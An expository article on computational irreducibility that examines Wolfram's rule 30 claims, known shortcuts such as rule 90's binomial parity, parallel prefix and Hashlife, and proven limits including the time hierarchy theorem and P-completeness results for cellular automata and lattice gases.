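# Computational irreducibility and the limits of predicting complex systems without simulating them

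## What computational irreducibility claims

Computational irreducibility is the idea that, for many systems, no method can predict their behavior much faster than running them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed it in the mid-1980s and made it central to his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). The idea concerns systems that follow fixed and fully known rules, some of them very simple. For an idealized planet orbiting a star, a formula gives the position at any future date without tracing the orbit in between. Wolfram holds that such formulas are the exception. If he is right, scientists can know a system's rules completely and still need a computation about as long as the system's own history to learn what it will do.

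### Rule 30

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, calls rule 30 his all-time favorite science discovery. It is a cellular automaton: a row of cells, each black or white, all changing together, where a cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight color patterns, so a rule of this type is a list of eight results. There are 256 such lists, known as the elementary rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, rule 30 is this one:

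| Left, center and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center cell at the next step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight results form the binary number 00011110, which is 30 in decimal. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) works through this numbering scheme, which is Wolfram's and is standard in the field. The table can also be written as the formula p XOR (q OR r), which gives the new color from the left, center and right cells p, q and r. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

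Take an endless white row with one black cell and call it step 0. The cell to the left of the black one has the pattern 001, the black cell itself has 010, and the cell to its right has 100. The table gives 1 for all three, so step 1 has three black cells in a row. For step 2 the patterns from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the results are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two more rounds of the same lookup complete the first five rows:

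```
step 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3    0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The center cell in Rule 30 goes black, black, white, black, black over the first five steps. The rule and the starting row are known exactly, and chance plays no part, but nobody has found a formula for the cell's color at step one million. Wolfram knows that color because he ran the rule. He has published the first billion colors of the center column, of which 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white, in an order that looks random.

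### Counting the cost of a prediction

A *process* is a system that moves from state to state by a fixed rule, in numbered steps, such as Rule 30 started from one black cell. *Simulation* means computing every intermediate state in order up to the wanted step, as in the five rows above, which end at step 4. A *shortcut* is a method that gives the state at any step n using an amount of computation that grows more slowly with n than simulation's does. Rule 254, which turns a cell black if it or either neighbor is black, has an easy shortcut. Starting from a single black cell, the black cells at step n are exactly those within n places of the start. Rule 90 also has a shortcut, but its formula is less obvious.

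The amount of computation can be measured in two ways. *Work* is the total number of elementary operations. To find rule 30's center cell at step n, a simulation needs to update only the cells that the starting cell can affect and that can themselves affect the result. These form a diamond of about n²/2 cells, so reaching step one million takes about half a trillion updates. *Parallel time* is the number of successive rounds when many processors work at once. With one processor per cell, the same simulation takes a million rounds.

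Constants like the ½ in n²/2 depend on details of the computer, so computer scientists mostly ignore them and compare growth rates. A computation takes O(n²) steps if, once n is large enough, the number of steps never exceeds a fixed multiple of n², so n²/2 steps is O(n²). If a computation takes O(log n) steps, the number of steps grows roughly with the number of digits in n, and one million has only 20 binary digits.

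To count operations, we also need to agree on a computer. The standard choice is the *Turing machine*, an imaginary device with a finite list of instructions that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. Wolfram suggests writing the digits of n on the tape and counting the machine's steps until it gives the color of the nth center cell. To qualify as a formula, a method would have to take only about log n steps.

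### The claim and the principle behind it

Physicists have long known that some systems are hard to describe with formulas. Newton wrote in 1684 that finding exact, easily calculated laws for many planets pulling on one another would exceed "the force of any human mind". According to Wolfram's notes to his 2002 book, scientists usually blamed such failures on poor models or too little cleverness. His experiments with cellular automata in the early 1980s led him to a different explanation, which he had formulated by 1984.

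Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, starts from the idea that physical laws transform an initial state much as a program transforms data, and that every computer is itself a physical system. He argues that predicting a system without following each step requires a predictor whose computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. Some systems, however, are universal, meaning that with a suitable starting state they can carry out any computation. No predictor can do more than that, so the only way to learn what a universal system will do is to follow it step by step. In a cellular automaton, a question about a cell at step n must include the digits of n, about log n of them. For simple rules, the answer can be found in the time it takes to read those digits. For a universal rule, he saw no alternative to simulating all n steps, which takes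 exponentially longer.

He is more careful about how common irreducibility is, and "suggests" that it is widespread in physics. He calls the last four of the seven cellular automaton patterns he printed "probably" irreducible. He also expects most chaotic systems to be irreducible, whether or not they are universal, because a system that cannot perform every computation may still perform some that have no shortcut.

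The 2002 book adds a general reason, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Wolfram's principle holds that nearly every process that is not obviously simple performs a computation "of equivalent sophistication". It sets an upper limit, which is that no process can perform a more sophisticated computation than a universal system. It also makes a claim that Wolfram calls much stronger, that almost every process reaches this limit unless its behavior is obviously simple. He extends this claim to simple starting states, such as a single black cell. Universality alone does not justify this extension, because it guarantees only that some starting state produces a sophisticated computation.

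Irreducibility follows from the principle because a general predictor must work faster than the system it predicts. That would take a more sophisticated computation than the system's own, which the principle rules out. Wolfram concludes that repetitive or nested behavior (the same pattern at ever larger scales) is always reducible and that practically everything else is not. His second argument concerns universal systems, which can imitate any other system. A universal system could imitate even a system meant to predict it, so the predictor would have to work faster than itself.

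Both arguments are incomplete. Universality concerns what a system can compute, and two universal computers can produce the same answers at very different speeds. Imitation also takes time. Suppose the rival runs twice as fast as the universal system, and the universal system needs ten steps to imitate one step of the rival. The universal system would then reach the answer later by imitating the rival than by running directly, so there is no contradiction. Repairing the argument requires theorems about running time.

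Much of the structure is therefore conjecture. Wolfram introduces the principle as a "bold hypothesis" and describes it as part law of nature, part abstract fact and part definition, which makes it hard to say what finding would refute it. The evidence that particular systems are irreducible is mostly failed searches for regularities that would allow a shortcut. Wolfram looked for them in the center column of rule 30 using statistical tests, large families of simple programs and neural networks, and he found none. He "strongly suspects" that rule 30 is irreducible, but no one has proved it. Mathematicians have, however, proved that universal systems exist and that some, such as rule 110, have very simple rules.

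The size of the supposed barrier has also changed. In 1985 it was the exponential gap between log n and n. In 2002 Wolfram wrote that prediction takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". In 2019 he asked whether finding the nth center cell of rule 30 needs work of at least order n, and said he did not doubt that someone could get below n². A method that takes order n^1.5 work would be a shortcut by the definition given above. Wolfram thus expects rule 30 to have a modest shortcut but still calls it irreducible, because he denies only that a large saving is possible.

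### Chaos, randomness and missing information

In a chaotic process, small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin a forecast, but the process can still have a shortcut. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. An error of one part in a billion ruins the result after about thirty steps. Yet the value after n steps is 2ⁿ times the starting number with the whole part dropped, and if the start is a known fraction, repeated squaring gives the answer in about log n multiplications. Wolfram agrees that sensitivity to the starting state does not by itself rule out formulas. Rule 30 is still difficult to predict when it starts from one black cell, where there is no error to grow.

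The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In algorithmic information theory, a string is random if its Kolmogorov complexity is not much less than its own length. Rule 30's center column passed every statistical test of randomness that Wolfram tried, but it is not random in this sense, because a few lines of code will print a billion cells of it. As far as anyone knows, it is still slow to compute. A stored record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, but looking up the toss at any position takes almost no work.

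Forecasts usually fail because information is missing. Meteorologists, for example, do not know the state of every parcel of air, and better instruments would help them. Computational irreducibility, if it holds, would limit prediction even with perfect instruments. As Wolfram states it, someone who already has all the information needed to work out the answer must still do the computation.

### Why the claim needs infinitely many cases

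No finite set of results can be computationally irreducible, because a program can store the answers. For example, a program can give the color of rule 30's center cell at step one million just by printing it, although somebody had to run rule 30 to write that program. A table can do the same for all the billion steps that Wolfram has published, and looking up an entry takes far less computation than simulating. A finite program cannot store answers to infinitely many cases, which is why Zwirn bases his definition on machines that take n as input and return the right value for all n.

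A statement about all step numbers n implies little about any one run. Wolfram noted in 1985 that one computer may do in a single step what another does in two. Halving the number of steps is useful, but it isn't a shortcut because the number still grows at the same rate. A true shortcut could have so much fixed overhead that it beats simulation only at step numbers nobody will ever need. Wolfram also points out that one can always construct some formula for what a cellular automaton does, so a formula is a shortcut only if evaluating it takes little computation.

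### What has no shortcut, and for whom

Even with all n included, people who accept irreducibility and people who reject it are often talking about different claims. One difference is whether the prediction has to be exact. Wolfram's claim is about the full state of a system, and his 1985 paper already grants that simpler computations can answer some questions about an irreducible system. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) objects that the message of irreducibility is misleading, because unpredictability depends on the level of description. The motion of the air molecules in a room is hopelessly complicated, yet pressure, volume and temperature obey the gas law pV = nRT. That is true, but the gas law does not locate a single molecule, so the example does not refute Wolfram's claim. The objection does succeed against the looser conclusion that such systems are unpredictable in every respect that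 matters.

Claims also differ in whether they cover every starting state or only typical ones. Even universal rules have simple starting states. Rule 110, for example, leaves an all-white row white forever. So even if no method can predict a rule's behavior from every start, most starts might still be easy to predict. Results about typical starts, in turn, may not apply to the particular one someone cares about. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) contains a theorem about typical starts. If every starting cell is an independent fair coin toss, the center cell is black with probability exactly one half at every later step. The lemma in the printed proof is false as worded, because it allows the two bits joined by XOR to depend on each other, and a bit XORed with itself always gives 0. The theorem is still true, because the leftmost starting cell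 that can affect the center enters the result only through an XOR and is independent of all the other starting cells. The theorem implies nothing about the single black cell start, which involves no randomness, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

A claim of irreducibility also depends on whether it concerns total work or parallel time, which is the number of rounds needed when many operations run at once. Wolfram speaks of tracing each of a system's steps and of spending as much effort as the system does, as if these were the same. But a method might reduce the number of rounds while increasing the total work, which would suit someone with a million processors and a deadline. Another might reduce the work without changing the number of rounds, which would still save electricity. A proof that rules out one kind of saving need not rule out the other.

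The last distinction is between having no known shortcut and having none at all. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it for binary digits. Wolfram notes that the effort still grows at least in proportion to n, so distant digits still take a lot of computation. But the discovery overturned an assumption based on a long failure to find a shortcut, and the case that rule 30 has no shortcut rests on the same kind of evidence. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), a mathematical study, leaves open how much computation the rule's center column requires. A fast program would settle the question. Showing that no such program exists requires a proof that covers every possible program, and Wolfram concedes that almost all the lower bounds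 known today are weak. Most of them are observations about information, such as that a computer needs about log n steps just to read the digits of n.

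## How shortcuts work where they exist

All known shortcuts depend on structure in a process's rule or in the patterns it produces. That structure determines how much a shortcut saves, and whether it saves work, parallel time or both.

### Repeated squaring

Suppose a population of bacteria starts from a single cell and every bacterium divides in two each generation. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022), a philosophical critique of computational irreducibility, gives three ways to compute the population after n generations. The first follows every bacterium and adds one for each division, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions. The second keeps only the total and doubles it n times. The third evaluates the formula 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, which takes about log n multiplications.

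For n = 20, repeated squaring starts by squaring 2 to get 2², squares that to get 2⁴, multiplies by 2 to get 2⁵, then squares twice more to get 2¹⁰ and 2²⁰. This takes five multiplications, compared with twenty doublings for the second method and 1,048,575 additions for the first. For n = 1,000, repeated squaring takes fourteen multiplications.

These counts treat every multiplication as one operation, so they understate the work when the numbers are long. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 decimal digits, and just writing out 2ⁿ takes time proportional to n. The full saving appears when the numbers stay short. For example, to find the last three digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, we can keep only the last three digits after each multiplication and get 376 after fourteen short multiplications.

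A process can have a shortcut even without a closed-form formula, one that gives the result for step n directly. The mathematician Rudy Rucker seems to interpret irreducibility as the absence of such a formula. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that even if the formula 2ⁿ did not exist, the second method would still need exponentially less computation than the first, although it goes through every generation in order. It saves work by ignoring which bacterium descended from which, since this doesn't affect the total.

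### Linearity and rule 90

Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbors is black, so the new color is the XOR of the left and right cells. This makes the rule *additive*, or linear. If you run it from two starting rows separately and XOR the results cell by cell, you get the same row as if you had run it from the XOR of the two starting rows.

When rule 90 starts from one black cell, the cell at offset x from it after t steps has the color C(t, (t+x)/2) modulo 2, where negative offsets are to the left. C(t, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of t, and "modulo 2" means that the cell is black if this number is odd and white if it is even. If t + x is odd, the cell is white. *Pascal's triangle and rule 90*, a note in Wolfram's 2002 book, gives this formula.

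The formula comes from counting paths. A path from the starting cell moves one place left or right at each step, and it ends at offset x if (t+x)/2 of its t moves go right. There are C(t, (t+x)/2) such paths. Because the rule uses XOR, a cell is 1 when the number of paths reaching it is odd and 0 when it is even.

Binomial coefficients soon become enormous, but their parity is easy to find. Two steps of rule 90 set each cell to the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right, because the cell's own starting value enters twice and cancels. By the same reasoning, 2ᵏ steps XOR the cells 2ᵏ places away. A thousand steps can therefore be computed in six leaps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. Each leap replaces every black cell with two copies, one to the left and one to the right.

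If a copy's leaps to the right add up to r, its leaps to the left add up to 1,000 − r, and it ends at offset 2r − 1,000. No two copies end on the same cell, so none cancel. The cell at offset x is black exactly when r = (1,000 + x)/2 is a sum of some of the six leaps. In binary, this means that every digit set in r is also set in 1,000. For offset −984, r is 8, and for offset −992 it is 4:

```
place value   512  256  128   64   32   16    8    4    2    1
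1000            1    1    1    1    1    0    1    0    0    0
r = 8           0    0    0    0    0    0    1    0    0    0
r = 4           0    0    0    0    0    0    0    1    0    0
```

The binary digit that is 1 in 8 is also 1 in 1,000, so the cell at offset −984 is black. The binary digit that is 1 in 4 is 0 in 1,000, so the cell at offset −992 is white. The test for odd binomial coefficients follows from a theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878. *Decomposition of Additive Cellular Automata* (2001) uses it to compute polynomials that describe additive automata on finite rows.

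Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, count about n² updates to simulate n full rows from one black cell, or a million for n = 1,000. Updating only the cells that affect the one being computed, as in the earlier count for rule 30, takes about 9,000 updates for the cell at offset −984, near the edge of the pattern, and about 250,000 for the center cell. The digit test takes ten comparisons for either cell. Computing a complete row directly takes longer, because it has 2n + 1 cells to write down, but Zwirn and Delahaye point out that this still takes only O(n) time.

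Additivity also helps with other starting rows. After 1,000 steps, a cell's color is the XOR of 64 starting cells, because each of the six leaps doubles the number of cells involved. That number depends on the binary digits of the step number. At step 1,023, whose ten binary digits are all 1, it is 1,024, and at step 1,024 it is two. Robison's *Fast Computation of Additive Cellular Automata* gives an algorithm for additive automata in general. When only one cell is nonzero at the start, the algorithm finds a single coefficient of a polynomial raised to a power.

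Wolfram Science's *Additive [cellular automaton] rules* lists only 8 additive rules among the 256 elementary ones, all of them trivial or essentially equivalent to rule 90 or rule 150. Rule 30 is not additive because it contains an OR. The patterns 010 and 001 each give black, so an additive rule would have to give white for their XOR, 011, but rule 30 gives black.

### Combining steps in parallel

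A *finite-state machine* reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A machine that checks parity, for example, has the states "even" and "odd". When it reads a 0 it keeps its state, and when it reads a 1 it switches. The steps don't have to be computed in order, even though the machine's state after the eighth symbol depends on its state after the seventh.

It does not, because each symbol stands for a function from states to states, in this case "keep" or "switch". Two functions in a row make another function of the same kind, and two switches make a keep. Composing functions is also associative: as long as their order stays the same, it does not matter which neighbors combine first. Many processors can therefore combine neighboring pairs at the same time, before anyone knows what state the machine will be in when it reaches them. With 0 for keep and 1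 for switch, the composition of two functions is their XOR:

```
input      1   0   1   1   0   1   1   0
round 1      1       0       1       1
round 2          1               0
round 3                  1
```

The final 1 means the eight bits contain an odd number of ones. Combining T symbols in pairs takes about log T rounds instead of T, but the total work is the same, since both methods need seven XORs for eight bits. Repeated squaring reduces the total work as well as the number of rounds, because all its steps are identical and one multiplication per round covers every pair.

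In *Data Parallel Algorithms*, Hillis and Steele (1986) used this tree arrangement on the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors, to add 65,536 numbers in about 200 microseconds. They also give a version that finds every intermediate result, such as the parity after each of the eight bits. It still needs only three rounds but performs 17 XORs, so saving parallel time can require extra work.

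Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel Prefix Computation* gives a method that uses 12 operations in the same three rounds, and fewer than 4n operations for n symbols. The method works for every finite-state machine. One of their examples is binary addition, where carries seem to require working from right to left. Each column of digits either creates a carry, stops one or passes it on, and these three functions combine in pairs just as keep and switch do. The general method produces essentially the same fast addition circuit that engineers already had, although that circuit had seemed to depend on special details of carrying.

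The method requires all the input symbols in advance and a small number of states. A function on s states is a table with s entries, and combining two functions means filling in a new table of the same size. A row of 100 black or white cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. For rule 30, whose pattern widens by two cells at every step, building tables of all possible rows would take far more computation than simulating the rule directly.

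### Hashlife

John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, stores the results it computes for blocks of cells and reuses them when the same blocks recur. It can run some Life patterns for a trillion steps in less time than a computer would take to count to a trillion.

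*An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time* (Rokicki, 2006) explains how Hashlife works. The program divides the grid into square blocks whose sides are powers of two. Each block consists of four blocks half as wide, down to single cells, and the program stores identical blocks only once. Once it has computed part of a block's future, it stores that result with the block.

For each block, Hashlife stores the future state of the central square, which is half as wide as the block. If the block has side 2ᵏ, that state is 2ᵏ⁻² steps ahead. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so nothing outside the block can reach the central square in that time. For a 4×4 block, the program computes the central 2×2 square one step ahead directly from the rule.

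Larger blocks take two stages. To advance the center of an 8×8 block by two steps, the program takes nine overlapping 4×4 blocks from it and looks up or computes the center of each after one step. The nine results are 2×2 squares that fit together into a 6×6 square. From this the program forms four overlapping 4×4 blocks and advances their centers by one more step. The resulting four 2×2 squares make up the 4×4 center of the original block, two steps later. The same procedure works at every larger size. *Life, part 35* (Lippert, 2020) applies it to a board of side 2²² and advances the center by 2²⁰ steps, or about a million.

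The recursion saves work only because the program reuses answers it has already stored. Without them, doubling a block's side means solving thirteen smaller problems, nine in the first stage and four in the second, while a plain simulation needs only eight times the work to double both the side and the number of steps. If only a limited number of different blocks of each size occur, each doubling of the time adds a roughly constant amount of work. Reaching step 2ᵏ then takes work proportional to k, an exponential saving.

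Rokicki used Hashlife to run a pattern called the breeder, whose population grows with the square of the number of steps, for a trillion steps. The program took less than a second and printed a population of 1,302,083,334,180,208,337,404. No computer could list that many cells one by one, but Hashlife counts the live cells in each stored block once and reuses that count wherever the block occurs.

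Hashlife loses its advantage in disordered regions, where few blocks repeat. There are 65,536 possible 4×4 blocks but 2⁶⁴ possible 8×8 blocks, about 18 billion billion, so almost every block of that size or larger in a disordered region is new. The program has to do the full recursion for each new block and also store and search for blocks. Rokicki found that even on most ordinary patterns, Hashlife is slower than a conventional program at first and speeds up enormously only after a warm-up period.

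The Game of Life is universal, and people use Hashlife to run patterns that act as Turing machines. But like rule 110, the Game of Life also has starting states whose evolution is easy to predict. The breeder is one of them because it keeps producing the same blocks.

### A chaotic process with a formula

The logistic map at parameter 4 takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84 and then 0.5376. The sequence soon looks irregular, and small errors in the start grow quickly, but there is a formula for every step:

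xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ θ), where θ is the angle with sin² θ = x₀

To derive the shortcut, write x as sin² θ. Then 1 − x is cos² θ, and the next value, 4x(1 − x), is 4 sin² θ cos² θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. For x = 0.3, the angle is about 33.21 degrees, and the next two values are the squared sines of 66.42 and 132.84 degrees, which are 0.84 and 0.5376.

Errors in the angle double as well, so each further step requires about one more binary digit of the starting value, and step 1,000 requires about 300 decimal digits. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, ordinary computers store numbers to seven to sixteen decimal digits, and sixteen digits are used up after about 53 steps, with or without the formula. Zwirn and Delahaye write that long-term prediction of a chaotic system would require infinitely precise initial conditions. Any given step requires only a finite number of digits,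 but that number grows without limit as the steps increase.

The formula still saves work because it needs only one long calculation, while simulation must carry all those digits through n successive multiplications. The saving depends on the starting value. Because sin² repeats every 180 degrees, only the fractional part of the angle divided by 180 degrees matters. This fraction follows the doubling process from the previous section, which has a fast shortcut when the start is a known fraction such as 1/7. If the map starts at exactly 0.3, the fraction starts at 0.1845…, and finding xₙ to a few decimals means finding that number's binary digits just after the nth.

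### What the shortcuts have in common

In each case, many steps combine into one operation that is not much more complicated than a single step. Doubling a number a thousand times is the same as multiplying it once by 2^1000, and running rule 90 for 512 steps gives each cell the XOR of two starting cells. Hashlife can look up the stored result of running a block for many steps.

Combining several steps of rule 30 into one lookup table does not provide a shortcut, because the table grows too quickly. A cell's color after two steps depends on five starting cells, so the table has 32 entries. After ten steps, it depends on 21 cells, and the table has 2,097,152 entries. For rule 90, XORing a short list of cells can replace a table of the same size, but nobody has found anything comparable for rule 30.

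As with the digits of π, failure to find such a structure is weak evidence that none exists. One reason is that the structure can be hidden by the way a process is first written. The doubling in 4x(1 − x) isn't apparent until someone rewrites x in terms of an angle. A search for simple formulas in x itself could go on for a long time without finding anything useful.

How a pattern looks doesn't reliably show whether it has a shortcut. When rule 90 starts from one black cell, ten digit comparisons are enough to predict any cell at step 1,000. Yet in his account of Wolfram's classification, Tabatabaei Ghomi uses rule 90 as the example of a class with random patterns, and reports Wolfram's claim that rules in this class can't be predicted without simulation. Wolfram avoids this mistake in his book by counting nested patterns like this one as reducible.

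Shortcuts can also go unnoticed for years. Life became widely known in 1970, and Gosper published Hashlife fourteen years later. Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether a direct way to compute the rows of rules 30 and 110 is impossible or just not obvious.

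## What has been proved about the absence of shortcuts

Mathematicians have proved that some questions require a minimum amount of total work whatever program is used, but those questions are artificial. Results on parallel time cover rule 110 and several models from physics, but they all depend on an unproved assumption.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem states that computers can answer more questions when they have more time. In Zwirn and Delahaye's version, n is the length of the input, f(n) is any time limit greater than n, and g(n) is any function that grows faster than log n. Some Turing machine can then answer a yes-or-no question in f(n) × g(n) steps that no Turing machine can answer in O(f(n)) steps. For example, a Turing machine can answer some questions in O(n² log² n) steps but not in O(n²).

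The proof uses a method called diagonalization. A program is a string of symbols, so one program can be the input to another. Number all the programs, and let D be a machine that reads a program, runs it on its own text and gives the opposite answer. With four invented programs, the answers might look like this:

| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 | Text of program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
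| Program 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Program 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no | yes |

D gives a different answer from program 1 when the input is the text of program 1, a different answer from program 2 when the input is the text of program 2, and so on. It therefore differs from every program on the list on at least one input. But D is a program too, so it should be on the list, and its answer can't differ from its own answer on the same input.

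A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose D stops after n² log² n steps and outputs "no" if the program it is simulating has not finished. D now contradicts only programs that finish in time. Simulating a program multiplies the number of steps by about log n, so D needs about n² log n steps to simulate a program that takes O(n²) steps. That fits within the limit once n is large enough, which the proof ensures by padding each program's text with meaningless symbols that lengthen the input without changing what the program does. D therefore contradicts every program that takes O(n²) steps, so none of them can solve the problem D solves. D doesn't contradict itself because it is too slow to finish simulating itself within the limit.

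D's question is about prediction because it asks what a program will answer within a certain number of steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of O(log² n). Some questions need more than O(n²) steps, but a program can answer them in only slightly more than n² log n. The universal machine adds another factor of log n when it runs such a program. If a new version of the machine were faster by much more than a factor of log² n on every input, it would answer such a question in O(n²) steps, which is impossible. Their published proof starts from a question that takes n² log² n steps, which leaves one factor of log n unaccounted for, but choosing a question closer to the limit fixes this.

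Wolfram's argument that a predictor of a universal system would have to run faster than itself is missing a bound on how much imitation slows a machine down. For Turing machines with several tapes, imitation multiplies the running time by only a logarithmic factor, so the argument works with a small loss. For an input of n = 1,000,000 symbols, (log₂ n)² is about 400.

The theorem covers all inputs together, so a predictor could still be much faster on most programs, as long as it isn't faster on some. The problem that D solves also has no use outside the proof.

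### Whether a fastest program exists

There may be no most efficient way to compute a process's states. This is a problem for the natural definition of an irreducible process, which is one where simulation is the most efficient way.

One difficulty in proving that no shortcut exists is that a computation can always be sped up by a constant factor. By the linear speed-up theorem, if a Turing machine takes f(n) steps, another machine can do the same job in εf(n) + n steps, for any positive ε, however small. The faster machine packs many symbols into one. If it treats ten binary cells as a single cell with 1,024 possible symbols, it can carry out several of the old steps in one new step. It needs the additional n steps to read the input, and it also needs a much longer list of instructions. Since someone can always reduce the number of steps this way, no particular number is the minimum, and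 the theory can compare only growth rates.

Growth rates also depend on the type of machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a string of length n reads the same backwards, because it has to keep moving between the two ends. A machine with two tapes can copy the string and compare in O(n) steps. Extra tapes give at most a quadratic speedup, since a one-tape machine can do in O(f(n)²) steps whatever a machine with several tapes does in f(n) steps. A claim that rule 30's center cell takes at least order n² work must therefore specify the type of machine.

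Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 creates a more serious problem. It shows that for some functions, every program has a much faster alternative. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, describe these as problems with no optimal algorithm. The speed-up can be as large as we like. For example, there is a function such that, for every program that computes it in T(n) steps, another program needs at most log T(n) steps for all but finitely many n. The same is true of the faster program, and so on without end.

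Such a function has no fastest program for a simulation to match. Any step-by-step computation of it would have a shortcut, and that shortcut would have another. However, Blum constructed these functions specifically to have this property, and his proof gives no practical way to find the faster programs. Zenil and colleagues add that some more constructive versions of the theorem only narrow the faster program down to a finite set, and the programs in that set may give some wrong answers.

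Blum's theorem is compatible with the limit on universal machines, because a faster program for one function speeds up only that function, while a faster universal machine would have to speed up every program it runs. The two theorems show that some functions cannot be irreducible and that a universal machine is irreducible up to logarithmic factors, but neither applies to rule 30.

### Parallel time

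Computer scientists study limits on parallel time by comparing two classes of problems. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᶜ steps on an input of length n, for some fixed c. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in O(logᵏ n) rounds, for some fixed k. Finding the parity of a string of n bits, which takes about log n rounds, is in NC.

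Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. Most computer scientists believe that P also contains problems outside NC, which they call inherently sequential, but nobody has proved that any exist.

Complexity theorists use *P-completeness* in place of a proof that a problem is inherently sequential. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. If one P-complete problem were in NC, the class of problems with fast parallel methods, then all of P would be. Proving that a problem is P-complete is therefore evidence that it is inherently sequential, and the evidence is as strong as the belief that P differs from NC.

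The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to determine the output of a network of AND, OR and NOT gates from the values of its inputs. It is P-complete because each cell of a Turing machine's tape depends on only a few cells one step earlier, so a layer of gates can compute each step from the one before. A machine that runs for t steps becomes a circuit about t layers deep. Moore writes in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* that a fast parallel method would have to evaluate many layers at once or find a way to skip most of them.

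To prove that predicting a process is P-complete, researchers show how to encode any circuit in its starting state. The process then evaluates the circuit as it runs, so a fast parallel method for predicting the process would also evaluate circuits quickly.

Moore does this for a cellular automaton that works by majority vote. In three dimensions, each cell has six neighbors, and at every step it takes the majority value among itself and those neighbors. A wire is a trough with walls of 1s. Each 0 on the floor of the trough has three 1s among its seven votes, one short of a majority. If a floor cell becomes 1, the next cell has a fourth 1 among its votes and also becomes 1, so a signal travels along the wire.

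Three wires meet at the central cell of each gate. In an AND gate, two of that cell's neighbors are permanently 1, so it needs signals from two wires to reach four votes. It then sends a signal along the third wire. In an OR gate, three neighbors are permanently 1, so one signal is enough. The automaton does not need NOT gates, because logical identities can move every NOT back to a circuit's inputs. Predicting the automaton is therefore P-complete in three or more dimensions.

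In one dimension the same automaton is easy to predict, since any two adjacent cells with equal values never change again. Moore left the two-dimensional case open. Wires cannot cross in a plane, and fast parallel methods exist for evaluating circuits with only AND and OR gates and no crossings.

Dimension can also affect how hard it is to predict a *freezing* automaton, in which cells can change in only one direction, for example from 0 to 1 but never back. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) describes a one-dimensional freezing rule that is easy to predict in parallel, and proves that predicting a two-dimensional extension of the rule is P-complete. Griffeath and Moore's *Life Without Death is P-complete* proves that prediction is also P-complete for a variant of the Game of Life. The proof builds wires and gates from growing "ladders" that can turn or block one another.

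### Lattice gases

Physicists use lattice gases to simulate fluids. Particles move along the lines of a grid and collide by simple rules. In the simplest version, called HPP, two particles that meet head-on leave at right angles to their original directions, and all other particles pass through each other.

In *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, Moore and Nordahl build circuits from these collisions. A particle moving upward represents "true", and its absence represents "false". In their AND gate, two input particles collide with two particles moving downward, and each collision sends a particle sideways. If both inputs are present, two of the sideways particles meet head-on and produce a new upward particle as the output. If either input is missing, that collision doesn't happen. With a suitable layout, the particles left over from one gate do not interfere with other gates, and a circuit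 with n gates takes time proportional to n. Moore and Nordahl prove the same result for FHP III, a lattice gas on a triangular grid that models fluids more realistically.

Even if P differs from NC, P-completeness rules out only very large savings in parallel time. Someone might still predict t steps in √t rounds, which would reduce a million rounds to a thousand. Moore and Nordahl prove a sharper result using a method due to Anne Condon. If someone could predict t steps of a lattice gas in t^α rounds, with α less than ½, then every problem in P would have a parallel method that reduces its time from t to some smaller power of t. Most computer scientists doubt this as well.

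The question is open between √t and t. Moore and Nordahl conjecture that no saving is possible, because a particle travels only a limited distance before it hits another. Their statement that explicit simulation is "probably the only way to predict a lattice gas" is also a conjecture.

### Predicting rule 110

Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. Earlier proofs for one-dimensional nearest-neighbor automata needed at least four colors, while rule 110 has two.

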